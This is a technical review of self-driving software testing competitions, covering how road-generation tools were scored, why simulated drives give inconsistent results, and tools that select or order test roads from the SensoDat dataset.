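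A coarser map would not necessarily have detected more repeats, as the 2022 contest's map of 100 cells shows. With the 60% weight removed from the 2022 DAVE-2 scores, failures divided by coverage is about 66 for AmbieGen, FreneticV and WOGAN, as it would be if every failure fell in a different one of 66 cells. If 15 failures landed at random among 66 cells, one or two would normally fall in a cell that already held another, so either the tools avoided repeats unusually well or the match is partly luck. In both years DAVE-2 failed so rarely that a run contained few repeats for any map to detect.

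Adding relative coverage for two drivers also weights their failures differently. In 2023, a DAVE-2 failure in a new cell added about 1/71 of a point to a run's score and a BeamNG.AI failure about 1/314, so a DAVE-2 failure counted more than four times as much. RoadSign got 0.034 of its 0.040 points from DAVE-2, although it found nearly as many failures of BeamNG.AI.

### Why failure counts for the two drivers can't be compared

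In the 2023 results, every tool except RoadSign found at least four times as many failures in BeamNG.AI as in DAVE-2. This doesn't show that DAVE-2 is the better driver, because the two had different speeds and tolerances.

At 25 km/h, tyres have more than enough grip on all but the tightest bends, so DAVE-2 fails mainly because it steers badly. BeamNG.AI can steer well and still fail because it reaches a bend too fast.

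Humeniuk and colleagues attribute the sixfold difference between AmbieGen's two failure counts in 2022 to DAVE-2's lower speed. DAVE-2 also had a lower tolerance, which raises its count because smaller departures count as failures, so the effect of speed alone could be larger than sixfold.

The number of drives differed too. Driving 100 metres takes about 5 seconds at 70 km/h and 14 seconds at 25 km/h, and CRAG tried only about half as many roads with DAVE-2 in three hours. Dividing failures by valid roads corrects for this and gives 16% and 5% for CRAG, but these percentages still reflect different speeds and different definitions of failure. In 2023 the organisers also used a different computer for each driver, and a faster computer can simulate more drives in three hours of real time.

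If the logs record the largest share of the car outside the lane on each drive, testers could remove the difference in tolerance without new simulations by recounting BeamNG.AI's failures at 0.1. Equalising the speed would require driving the roads again, for instance with BeamNG.AI limited to 25 km/h.

Failure counts from different years are also hard to compare, even for the same driver. WOGAN found 330 failures of BeamNG.AI per run in 2022 but 23 in 2023, although the speed limit and the tolerance were the same. In 2022, Gambi and colleagues set a limit of two hours of simulated driving time, which makes the result independent of the computer's speed. WOGAN used it to test 1,146 valid roads, at about 6 simulated seconds each. In 2023, the limit was three hours of real time, and WOGAN tested about 400. The failure rate per valid road also fell, from 29% to 6%. One likely reason is that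 WOGAN learns during the test, so with fewer drives in total, it had fewer left after learning which roads are hard. The simulator version had also changed, and a partly different team entered the tool.

### 2024: many failures with little variety

Only three tools, CRAG, AmbieGenVAE and OptAngle, entered in 2024. Biagiola and Klikovits attribute the drop to a new contest on testing drones. They kept the previous year's settings, gave each tool six runs with each driver, and ran everything on the same model of computer. Half the score now came from the feature map and half from clustering the failures.

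| Driver | Tool | Failures per run | Feature map | Cluster coverage | Entropy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI | AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| BeamNG.AI | CRAG | 41.2 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| BeamNG.AI | OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| DAVE-2 | CRAG | 16.8 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| DAVE-2 | AmbieGenVAE | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
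| DAVE-2 | OptAngle | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

CRAG won with an average of 0.41 over the two drivers, followed by AmbieGenVAE with 0.24 and OptAngle with 0.13.

BeamNG.AI failed on 46% of OptAngle's valid roads, compared with 14% of CRAG's and 15% of AmbieGenVAE's, but OptAngle scored lowest on all three measures of variety. CRAG's 41 failures occupied at most 41 cells, which means all the tools together reached at most about 375. OptAngle reached 5% of those, or at most about 19 cells, so its 167 failures averaged at least about nine per cell.

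OptAngle's failures made up about 65% of all the BeamNG.AI failures that the organisers clustered. K-means tends to split dense regions into several clusters, which should have favoured OptAngle, yet it covered the fewest clusters.

With DAVE-2, the clustering scores determined the result. The feature-map scores were 0.14 or lower and counted for half of the total, so they contributed only 0.07 of CRAG's 0.54 points, and clustering contributed the other 0.47. CRAG led AmbieGenVAE by 0.36, of which the map accounted for 0.06. AmbieGenVAE finished second, ahead of OptAngle, because its failures were spread over more clusters. The two had tied on the feature map, and OptAngle had found slightly more failures.

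Cluster scores are high for DAVE-2 partly because there were at most six clusters. CRAG averaged 17 failures per run, enough to reach nearly every cluster. AmbieGenVAE scored low mostly because it found few failures. CRAG also found about three-quarters of the pooled DAVE-2 failures, so the clusters mainly reflect the ways CRAG's own roads made the network fail.

OptAngle averaged 3.0 failures of DAVE-2 per run, but at least two of its six runs found none. It covered an average of 13% of at most six clusters, which is at most 0.8 clusters per run, or fewer than five over the six runs. Every run with a failure covers at least one cluster, so at most four runs found a failure.

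The clustering didn't change the overall winner. Adding the feature-map scores for both drivers, as in 2023, gives 0.25 for CRAG, 0.15 for AmbieGenVAE and 0.07 for OptAngle. But the clustering made the result with DAVE-2 count for much more than the result with BeamNG.AI, because the best score was 0.54 with DAVE-2 and 0.30 with BeamNG.AI. CRAG would still have won if its score with BeamNG.AI had been as low as OptAngle's.

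CRAG is also the only tool that entered in both 2023 and 2024, with the same speed limits, tolerances and time. The number of failures it found per run went from 43 to 41 for BeamNG.AI, but rose from 6 to 17 for DAVE-2. The CRAG team had improved the tool, and the organisers had also moved the DAVE-2 runs to another computer, on which CRAG tested 204 roads instead of 134. The extra drives don't explain the whole increase, because the share of valid roads on which DAVE-2 failed also rose, from 5% to 8%.

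### How much the rankings support

Large gaps between tools probably reflect real differences in performance. In 2022, the difference between WOGAN's and AmbieGen's counts for BeamNG.AI was more than four times the larger standard deviation. In 2024, CRAG found more than five times as many failures of DAVE-2 as either rival did.

The order of tools ranked next to each other is less certain. With DAVE-2 in 2022, AmbieGen averaged 4.2 more failures than FreneticV over ten runs each, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.4, so chance could easily explain it. In 2023, CRAG led RIGAA with DAVE-2 by 30 failures to 21, summed over five runs. EvoMBT came fourth, and about three more failures of DAVE-2 over its five runs would have brought it level with WOGAN in third.

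None of the four contest reports gives a significance test for the road generators, although Panichella and colleagues and Gambi and colleagues used such tests in the Java half of their contests. With so few runs, a test could have shown little. If all five runs of one tool beat all five of another, a two-sided rank test, which uses only the order of the results, gives a *p*-value of 2/252, or 0.008. Six tools form 15 pairs, and the usual correction for 15 comparisons lowers the limit from 0.05 to 0.0033. No pair of tools could have met it with five runs each, which is what they had with DAVE-2 in 2023. With six runs each, the lowest possible value is 0.002, so a pair could meet the limit only if every run of one tool beat every run of the other.

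The Java contest also included Randoop, a random test generator, as a baseline. In 2022 it scored higher than three of the six other tools. The road contests had no such baseline, so their rankings don't show whether a tool's search beat random generation. Random roads might have beaten the lower-ranked tools. In 2023, Spirale found less than one failure of BeamNG.AI in three hours. In the WOGAN team's own experiment, random roads averaged 8.7 failures in two hours, under a stricter definition of failure but with no speed limit.

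The results with DAVE-2 depend on the weaknesses of one trained network. GenBo's results for versions of DAVE-2 saved during a single training run showed how much these weaknesses can vary. A generator whose roads happen to expose one network's weaknesses may lose its advantage after retraining. Testing the generators on several networks trained from different random starting values would show whether the ranking depends on the network, but would take more simulation time.

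The entrants also had both drivers in advance and could tune their tools to them. Biagiola and Klikovits did not disclose the final 2024 settings beforehand, but they reused the ones published after the 2023 contest, which a returning team could have guessed. CRAG's two wins are good evidence that it is good at finding failures of these two drivers in BeamNG.tech at these speeds. A test on an unfamiliar driver would better show whether its method works in general.

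Since 2025, entrants in the self-driving contests have chosen among existing roads or put them in order, rather than generating new ones. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025) describes a contest to choose among roads generated by Frenetic, FreneticV and AmbieGen. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) and *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) describe contests to put roads in order.

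## Why the same road can pass once and fail once

The same lane-keeping system can stay in its lane on a road and, minutes later, leave the lane on the same road in the same simulator. Software testers call such a test flaky. A failure count ignores this variation because it treats the result of a drive as a property of the road. Flaky results matter most when searching for the point where driving starts to fail, because the result there depends on a few centimetres.

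### How two identical drives drift apart

A simulator computes the forces on the car, moves it a little, and repeats. The length of these time steps affects the car's path. In CARLA's default mode, according to *Synchrony and time-step*, each step covers as much simulated time as the computer needed to compute it, so a background program that briefly slows the computer changes the physics. BeamNG's *Deterministic Mode* describes a similar setting, which bases simulated time on the real time since the last frame.

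Simulators also do several jobs at once. BeamNG.tech runs physics, graphics and collision detection on separate threads, as BeamNG's *Tight Coupling* explains, and the order in which the threads finish can differ between drives. The order of additions can change their sum, because computers round after each one. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that rounding alone causes no variation, since the same program on the same machine makes the same rounding errors every time. The variation comes from the order of operations, which neither threads nor graphics processors guarantee.

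A driver that runs outside the simulator, as DAVE-2 does, adds a delay. If the simulator doesn't wait for the network, the car keeps moving while the network computes. At 25 km/h, a steering command that arrives 0.1 seconds late reaches the car 0.69 metres further along the road. If nothing else changes, the car drives the same arc but starts it that much later, so after a quarter turn it is 0.69 metres too far out.

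The camera images can also differ between runs. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, noticed that both CARLA and BeamNG.tech add random noise to each frame. The noise can affect DAVE-2 but not BeamNG.AI, which uses no images.

The neural network is unlikely to cause these differences. The two systems with neural networks that Amini and colleagues tested always gave the same output for the same input. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin looked for the first moment at which two drives of the same scenario differed. In CARLA, 217 of 220 scenarios diverged within the first three sensor readings, or about a tenth of a second, so they attribute the divergence to the way the simulator sets up a scenario. In MetaDrive, another open-source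 driving simulator, only 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, and in 9 of these the driver's command differed first.

Osikowicz and colleagues also report that the similarity between two CARLA drives fell below 10% after 12 seconds. This figure is the product of the similarities of all readings and commands up to that point, about 480 numbers, so even a total of 10% corresponds to an average similarity of about 99.5% per number.

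### How often the result changes

Amini and colleagues ran each test ten times in five set-ups. They had switched on synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the driver's command before moving on, and fixed the random seeds they could control. They called a test "hard flaky" if it both passed and failed, and "soft flaky" if its score varied between runs.

| Simulator and driver | Tests | Lane-keeping result changed | Range over all requirements |
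|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.tech, BeamNG.AI, contest road | 1,000 | 0.9% | Lane-keeping only |
| BeamNG.tech, BeamNG.AI, town with traffic | 1,000 | 67% | 22–74% |
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 6% | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several networks and a conventional controller) | 1,000 | 1.2% | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one network) | 100 | 40% | 0–40% |

On the contest's kind of road, only nine roads in 1,000 switched between passing and failing. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues put the share at between 1% and 5%, depending on how they defined a failure. The same driver in the same simulator was far less consistent in a town with other cars, so testing on an empty road removes most of the inconsistency.

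The 0.9% comes from random roads, so it is a poor guide to how often a search will find flaky ones. Most random roads are easy, and a car that stays a metre inside its lane passes every time despite small variations. In the earlier experiments with random roads, BeamNG.AI failed on about 26 in 1,000. If the failure rate was similar here, there was about one flaky road for every three failing ones. Amini and colleagues describe the lane-keeping score on these roads as an average over the whole drive, so a brief departure barely changes it. The score was less stable than the verdict, varying on 12.8% of the roads by more than 5% of the largest variation they saw.

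Amini and colleagues give no figure for DAVE-2. The closest comparison is between Pylot and Transfuser, which drove in the same simulator with the same kind of tests. Amini and colleagues attribute Transfuser's higher rate of inconsistent results to its being a single network, with nothing to correct its reactions to tiny changes in the image, whereas Pylot has a controller that can smooth them out. DAVE-2 is also a single network from image to steering, so it may be less consistent than BeamNG.AI on the same roads.

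Osikowicz and colleagues found flaky results in 96 of Bench2Drive's 220 CARLA scenarios (43.6%) and in 3 of 1,000 MetaDrive scenarios, again with ten runs each. Their definition is stricter, since a scenario counts as flaky if the number of violations changes between runs, even if every run fails. Lane-keeping was among the steadier requirements. The number of lane departures had an average standard deviation of 0.02 across the flaky CARLA scenarios, compared with 0.32 for vehicle collisions and 0.47 for driving too slowly.

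Ten runs can miss rare variations. In an early CARLA test by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 repeats were practically identical and three deviated by more than 10 centimetres. At that rate, 100 repeats would have a 74% chance of showing no such deviation.

### What a search does with an unlucky drive

Amini and colleagues compared two random searches in the BeamNG.tech town. Driving each of 1,000 scenes once revealed 240 lane-keeping failures, while driving each scene ten times and keeping the worst result revealed 669. They conclude that repeating tests finds considerably more failures, but the second search used ten times as many drives. At the same rate, driving 10,000 different scenes once each would have produced about 2,400 failures. Repeating drives is an inefficient way to find more failures, but it is the only way to learn whether a failure will happen again.

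Variation between drives is especially a problem for a search that keeps its best roads. Deeper uses a (μ + λ) strategy, in which a road with an unusually bad drive keeps that score and stays in the population, even though the next drive might go well. Over many generations, the population fills with roads whose scores are partly due to difficulty and partly due to chance. Driving the surviving roads again in each generation and averaging the results would correct this.

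Frontier pairs, in which the car keeps its lane on one road and leaves it on a similar one, suffer more. If road A fails in a share *p* of its drives and road B in a share *q*, the chance that exactly one of them fails when each is driven once is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

| Failure rate of A | Failure rate of B | Chance that one drive each gives a frontier pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
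| 10% | 90% | 82% |
| 30% | 70% | 58% |
| 30% | 30% | 42% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% |

Two roads that both fail in 30% of drives are equally hard, but if each is simulated once, there is a 42% chance that one passes and the other fails, which makes them a frontier pair. A search that tries ten such pairs in the same neighbourhood has a 99.6% chance of recording at least one frontier pair.

DeepJanus makes this worse when it replaces an archived pair with a nearby one whose roads are more alike, because the more alike two roads are, the more likely they are to have nearly the same failure rate and differ in outcome only by luck.

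The same road can pass once and fail once because the car's position varies by a few centimetres between drives. In CARLA's synchronous mode, Chance and colleagues repeated a scene with two cars that didn't collide 1,000 times, and the standard deviation of a car's position reached 3 centimetres. If a lane margin followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, a road with an average margin of 1.6 centimetres would fail in about 30% of drives, and one with an average of 7 centimetres would fail in 1%.

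### How many drives a failure rate needs

A tester who wants to know a road's failure rate *p* to within ±*e*, with 95% confidence, needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

drives. For a rate of 30% and a precision of 10 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.01, or 81 drives. The table uses the average durations that Amini and colleagues measured: one minute on a contest road, 5.6 minutes with Pylot and 12 minutes with Transfuser.

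| Precision for a 30% failure rate | Drives per road | At 1 min | At 5.6 min | At 12 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±20 points | 21 | 21 min | 2 h | 4 h |
| ±10 points | 81 | 1.4 h | 7.6 h | 16 h |
| ±5 points | 323 | 5.4 h | 30 h | 65 h |

Most of these studies use ten drives per road, which give only a rough estimate of the road's failure rate. Three failures in ten drives are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. Ten passes in a row don't rule out a rate of 25%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 consecutive passes.

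The formula assumes that the drives are independent, but Amini and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. In their BeamNG.tech town, the number of scenes that failed at least once in ten drives equals the number that were flaky, meaning they passed some drives and failed others, for all four requirements. If both counts come from the same drives, no scene failed more than nine times. Of the 744 scenes that broke the rule on distance to other cars, at most about 670 should then fail when each is driven once, but the search that drove each scene once found 712. Something may carry over from one drive to the next. If so, testers should restart the simulator between repeats or shuffle their order.

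Repeating every drive in a search takes too long. At 80 seconds per drive, driving each road ten times would lengthen a DeepJanus run of 1,200 roads from 27 hours to 11 days. Repeating only the roads in the final archive takes much less time. The well-trained DAVE-2 had about 14 frontier pairs per run, so driving both roads in each pair ten times would take about six hours.

A simple rule could then keep a pair only if one road fails at least six more times than the other. This would keep 96% of the pairs with failure rates of 10% and 90%, but only 0.6% of those in which both roads fail 30% of the time. The rule can't recover pairs that the search missed because of an unlucky drive.

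### Making the drives repeatable

The first remedy is a fixed time step, which testers can get in BeamNG by setting any nonzero speed factor in deterministic mode. The simulation may then no longer run in real time, but a later version of the Python interface also lets testers use this mode to run BeamNG faster than real time. The steps must not be too long, because according to CARLA's *Configuring the simulation*, the physics no longer matches the rest of the simulation below 10 frames per second.

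A fixed step and synchronous mode don't make a simulator fully repeatable, since Amini and colleagues measured all their rates with synchronous mode on. The load on the computer also matters. When Chance and colleagues kept the processors at or below 75% of capacity and ignored everything after a collision, every scene repeated to within a centimetre. Keeping the load this low means a tester can run fewer simulations at once on one machine. Chance and colleagues also tried several of the game engine's own settings for more deterministic behaviour, without a significant improvement.

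Fixed seeds make deliberate randomness, such as the behaviour of other traffic, repeatable. On an empty road, there is little to seed apart from camera noise. A fixed seed also hides variation in the results that a tester may want to know about. If DAVE-2 passes a road with one pattern of noise and fails it with another, a test with a fixed seed will repeat only one of those results, which may not be representative.

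Some software can be made fully repeatable. *RSLCPP* (2026) presents a way to run programs built on ROS 2, a common robotics framework, in a fixed order. All 600 runs of a synthetic benchmark, on several kinds of processor, gave identical results. A program that estimates position from laser scans also gave repeatable results with this method, but without it the results varied considerably with the hardware. The method requires driving software that runs on ROS 2, and the systems tested with the road generators don't.

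In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduce failures without the simulator. They record the messages between the parts of a driving system and replay them to the planning part alone. This reproduced all 658 collisions they had found, every time, and cut the time needed by 44 to 78%. DAVE-2 has no separate planning part, so replaying recorded images to it would be offline testing, and a developer couldn't use that to check whether a repaired network keeps its lane.

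### Finding the flaky tests and deciding what to do with them

Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single drive whether a test is flaky, meaning that its score varies between repeated drives. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine the share of flaky tests found with the share of alarms that were correct, were 0.85 for CARLA's autopilot, 0.82 for Pylot and 0.96 for the BeamNG.tech town. They left out the contest roads, partly because so few were flaky. They trained each classifier on 1,000 tests, each driven ten times, which took about two weeks of simulation for the BeamNG.tech town. A classifier may not work for another simulator or driver.

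The number of drives saved depended on the set-up. A search with the classifier needed 4,396 drives for 1,000 BeamNG.tech tests, instead of 10,000. A rule of driving every test twice, and continuing only while the scores differed by more than a threshold, needed 4,153 drives and got better lane-keeping results. With Pylot, the classifier needed 3,631 drives and the rule needed 7,391. The rule is the better first choice for a lane-keeping team because it needs no training.

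Birchler and colleagues discarded their flaky roads. *SensoDat* (2024), which describes a dataset of simulated drives, points out that a flaky test in an automatic build can block a release even though the driving software has no bug. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* notes that few alternatives to discarding exist and proposes trusting tests on which several simulators agree. Discarding is reasonable for training data, but in a frontier search it removes the roads closest to the frontier. Flaky drives also usually contain nothing physically impossible. Amini and colleagues watched the videos of 40 flaky CARLA tests and found an impossible event in only one, in which the streets disappeared.

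Another option is to make the failure more repeatable. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) cut parts out of failing tests for an elevator dispatcher and a small robot, then reran the shortened tests repeatedly to check that the same failure remained. The shortened tests often failed more consistently than the originals. For a road, this would mean removing bends that the car passes without trouble before the one where it fails. Each cut has to be checked with repeated runs, so Valle and colleagues run the full statistical check only when necessary.

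Osikowicz and colleagues recommend measuring a simulator's flakiness before the main experiment by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. On contest roads, at one minute per drive, the same test would take five hours. The sample should include roads on which the car nearly fails, since 30 random roads would probably include no flaky ones.

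Testers can drive the important roads several times and report "failed in 3 of 10 drives" instead of a single pass or fail, as Bulat and colleagues do when they estimate the chance of getting through a gap. The lane margins from those drives add information without any extra simulation. Ten passes with margins between 0.5 and 0.6 metres are much better evidence of safe driving than ten passes with margins between 0.05 and 0.6 metres.

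## Choosing which roads to simulate

After changing the driving software, a team uses regression testing to check whether the car still keeps its lane on roads it has driven before. Earlier searches often leave thousands of these roads, and simulating them all again takes too long. *SensoDat*, the dataset behind most recent work on this problem, holds 32,580 roads. At a minute per road, one computer would need more than three weeks to simulate them all, and would spend most of that time on roads where the car has no trouble.

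Test selection picks only some of the roads to simulate. Test prioritization keeps them all but puts the likely failures first, so that a tester who runs out of time has already simulated the most useful ones. In both cases a program has to judge a road before anyone simulates it.

The roads in *SensoDat* come from three generators entered in the road contests: 12,496 from AmbieGen, 12,135 from Frenetic and 7,949 from FreneticV. BeamNG.AI drove them all, and the dataset records each car's path and the readings of 81 simulated sensors, such as wheel speed and brake temperature. The roads are grouped into 36 collections of 47 to 973 roads, and all roads in a collection share the same generator, driver settings and definition of failure.

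### Scoring a selection or an order

*SensoDat* already records how each drive ended, so organisers can score a tool without running the simulator. Two scores suit selection:

time-to-fault ratio = simulation time of the selected roads / number of them that fail

fault-to-selection ratio = number of selected roads that fail / number of selected roads

If a tool selects 20 roads that take 1,000 seconds to simulate and the lane-keeping system fails on 8 of them, the simulation time per failure is 125 seconds and the fraction of selected roads that produce a failure is 0.4. Neither ratio includes the failures on roads that the tool left out, so a tool that selects only one road scores 1.0 on the second ratio if the system fails on that road.

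The usual score for an order is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For *n* roads, of which *m* fail at positions TF₁ to TFₘ,

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + … + TFₘ) / (*n* × *m*) + 1 / (2*n*)

For 10 roads with failures at positions 1, 2 and 5, the score is 1 − 8/30 + 1/20, or 0.783. It would be 0.85 with the failures at positions 1, 2 and 3, and 0.15 with them at 8, 9 and 10. A random order averages 0.5. When *m* of *n* roads fail, the best possible score is 1 − *m*/(2*n*), so it falls as more roads fail and is 0.75 when half of them do.

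A cost-aware version replaces positions with accumulated simulation time, because an early failure on a long road can take longer to reach than a later one on short roads. In the reports on both 2026 contests, Aryan and colleagues print its last term as 1/(2*m*). If all roads take equally long, the two scores should agree, which requires 1/(2*n*). With the printed formula, the example above scores 0.90, more than a perfect order can score. The random baseline in the contests scored 0.52 on this measure, about what the printed formula would produce, instead of 0.50. The effect is small in large suites and similar for every tool.

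### SDC-Scissor: road features and a classifier

SDC-Scissor, the selection tool by Khatiri and colleagues, describes a road with 16 numbers, including its length, the number of left and right turns, the total angle it turns through, and the average and extreme values of the turns' angles and radii. A standard classifier, such as logistic regression or a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), learns from roads with known outcomes to predict whether a new road is safe.

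The training roads were generated randomly by AsFault. BeamNG.AI drove them at three levels of aggression, taking bends faster at higher levels. A second planner, Driver.AI, drove the roads that BeamNG.AI had driven at the moderate level. Like BeamNG.AI, it has access to the whole road, but it computes the highest safe speed for each turn as √(μ*gr*), where μ is the friction between tyre and road, *g* is gravitational acceleration and *r* is the radius of the turn.

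The last column of the table shows the accuracy of giving every road the same answer, whichever of "safe" and "unsafe" is more common.

| Driver | Roads | Share that failed | Best classifier's accuracy | Same answer for every road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI, cautious | 1,178 | 26% | 66% | 74% |
| BeamNG.AI, moderate | 5,638 | 45% | 71% | 55% |
| BeamNG.AI, reckless | 1,729 | 96% | 93% | 96% |
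| Driver.AI | 5,630 | 19% | 57% | 81% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 93.4% is for the reckless driver, for which labeling every road unsafe would have been more accurate. Accuracy is a poor measure here, partly because Khatiri and colleagues trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe roads so that the classifier would not favor the more common kind. A tester cares more about what share of the flagged roads fail. With logistic regression, 78% of flagged roads failed for the moderate driver, compared with 45% of all roads. The figures were 43% and 26% for the cautious driver, and 23% and 19% for Driver.AI, where the classifier was hardly better than picking roads at random.

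This saves more time when failures are rare. Khatiri and colleagues counted how many roads the moderate driver had to drive before it failed on ten. When 5% of the available roads were unsafe, random selection needed 171 roads and SDC-Scissor about 99, which cut the simulation time from 2 hours 21 minutes to 1 hour 24 minutes. When 70% were unsafe, random selection needed 14 roads and SDC-Scissor 11.

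The classifier doesn't need much data to be useful. In six hours of generating and driving new roads, a version trained on more than 5,600 roads found 265 failures. A version that began with 60 roads and retrained as it went found 256, and plain random generation found 195.

### Ordering roads by how much they differ

A tester can also order roads without knowing which ones failed before. The program describes each road by features like SDC-Scissor's and measures how much two roads differ by the distance between their feature lists. A genetic algorithm then searches a population of complete orders of the suite, mutating an order by swapping two roads. An order is fitter if each road differs strongly from those before it, especially near the front. A search with several objectives can also favour roads that are quick to drive. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues developed orderings of this kind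 in *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments*.

Suppose a suite has two nearly identical hairpins and a gentle S-bend. Ordering by predicted difficulty puts both hairpins first, while ordering by difference puts the S-bend between them. If the hairpins fail for the same reason, the tester learns more from ordering by difference but may get a lower APFD, because APFD counts every failing road as a separate fault. Ordering by difference also doesn't learn from old results, so it can't become biased toward the failures of one lane-keeping system. Its weakness is that an unusual road is not necessarily a hard one. All the entrants in the 2026 contests learned from past failures, so the contests provide no evidence on how the two approaches compare.

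### Reading the road as a sequence

Güllü, Shah and Pfahl (2025), in *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars*, found that summary features such as the number of turns hardly differed between the safe and unsafe roads in a set of 10,000. A sharp bend near the start is often harmless because the car hasn't yet picked up speed, but a gentle bend after a long straight can throw the car off the road. Two roads with the same average angle and tightest radius may differ in where their bends come.

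Their tool, ITS4SDC, therefore processes the road piece by piece. It takes 197 points along the road and computes the length of each segment between neighbouring points and its change of angle from the previous segment. These pairs go into a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. ITS4SDC processes the road in both directions because BeamNG.AI adjusts its speed to bends that are still ahead. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the tool selects roads that score 0.5 or lower.

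Güllü and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 roads generated by Frenetic. BeamNG.AI drove these roads at up to 120 km/h with a tolerance of 0.5 and failed on 3,853 of them. Güllü and colleagues also had a second set of 3,559 valid roads, produced by the same generator and driven in the same simulator with the same settings.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Calling every road safe |
|---|---|---|---|
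| First set | First set, on held-out roads | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Second set | Second set, on held-out roads | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| First set | Second set | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Second set | First set | 0.64 | 0.61 |

SDC-Scissor's classifiers averaged 0.61 on both sets, so on these roads they did no better than calling every road safe. ITS4SDC did much better on the first set but only slightly better on the second, although the driver was the same. Güllü and colleagues suggest that the second set was too small to train on. That can't explain the result in the third row, where the network was trained on the whole first set. Judging by its precision and recall, about half the roads it flagged there would fail, compared with 37% of all roads.

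The 0.87 may be partly inflated, because a random split puts some of Frenetic's reversed and mirrored versions of a failing road in the training data and others in the test data. The network can do well on those test roads by recognising their similarity to roads it was trained on.

ITEP4SDC is the same team's tool for prioritization. It adds curvature to the two inputs, which Gullu, Shah and Pfahl (2026), in *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition*, compute from three neighbouring points as

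κ = 4*A* / (*d*₁₂ × *d*₂₃ × *d*₁₃)

Here *A* is the area of the triangle formed by the three points, and the *d*s are the lengths of its sides. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (20, 5) metres, the area is 25 square metres and the curvature is 0.043 per metre, a radius of about 23 metres. The network was trained on *SensoDat* and, as before, has a single LSTM layer with 220 cells. ITEP4SDC puts the roads with the highest predicted risk first.

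### The 2025 contests: selecting roads

For each of the 36 collections, the organisers gave every tool 80% of the roads with their outcomes, for any training it needed, and asked it to select from the remaining 20%. A tool received only the points of each road. The baseline selected each road with a probability of one half. The table uses the averages in *ICST Tool Competition 2025*. The last column is the product of two of these averages, so it is approximate.

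| Tool | Roads selected | Share of them that failed | Simulation seconds per failure | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 0.80 | 65 | 55 |
| DRVN Tool | 14 | 0.74 | 73 | 10 |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 0.54 | 116 | 39 |
| CertiFail | 48 | 0.52 | 129 | 25 |
| DETOUR | 68 | 0.47 | 124 | 32 |
| Random | 88 | 0.38 | 156 | 33 |

ITS4SDC scored best on both official ratios and found by far the most failures, about four-fifths of those available. DRVN Tool came second on the ratios, but it selected so few roads that it missed most of the failures. DETOUR took a minute to train and found about as many failures as random selection, with 20 fewer drives.

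ITS4SDC initialised in 0.3 seconds, so it must have been trained beforehand. Its 80% is hard to reconcile with its poor results on its team's second set of roads. Either that set was unusual, or the contest version had been trained on roads much like those in *SensoDat*, which had been public for a year.

The contest also had a diversity score, on which the tools hardly differed. The score was the average curvature of the selected roads, which measures how sharply they bend rather than how varied they are. A tool that selected the same road 50 times would get that road's curvature as its score.

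Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025) report in *SBFT Tool Competition 2025* that only one tool entered the contest at SBFT that spring, so it could be compared only with the random baseline. The tool, Prakash Aryan's RoadGeom, combines a transformer that learns from road geometry with search-based optimisation, according to *RoadGeom Transformer-SDCTest at the SBFT 2025 Tool Competition* (2025).

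### The 2026 contests: ordering roads

In 2026 the task changed to prioritization. The organisers drew suites of 10 to 200 roads at random from the whole dataset instead of using the 36 collections unchanged, because entrants could have predicted that benchmark. ITEP4SDC was the only entrant at SBFT. Aryan and colleagues compared the four ICST entrants with ITEP4SDC and with a random order.

| Tool | Method | APFD | Seconds to first failure | Suites it managed to order |
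|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadFury | Transformer | 0.80 | 52 | 100% |
| ITEP4SDC | LSTM | 0.79 | 55 | 14% |
| EagleSemble | Several models combined | 0.78 | 46 | 14% |
| RTE4SDC | Transformer | 0.77 | 48 | 100% |
| KSERESNET | Convolutional network | 0.62 | 78 | 100% |
| Random | None | 0.50 | 146 | 100% |

The scores cover only the suites that a tool ordered. ITEP4SDC ordered 5,941 of 41,600, and EagleSemble 521 of 3,600. If the tester used a random order for the suites a tool failed to order, both tools would average about 0.54, well below KSERESNET.

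Aryan and colleagues have not found the cause. One possibility is that a few roads in the dataset have an unexpected format and that the tools cannot order any suite containing one of them. If 3% of the roads had such a format, the tools would order 74% of the 10-road suites but only 5% of the 100-road suites, and about 14% overall. Güllü and colleagues name the need for fixed-size inputs as a drawback of networks such as theirs. If this is the cause, it should be easy to fix, and the two tools' scores come mostly from short suites.

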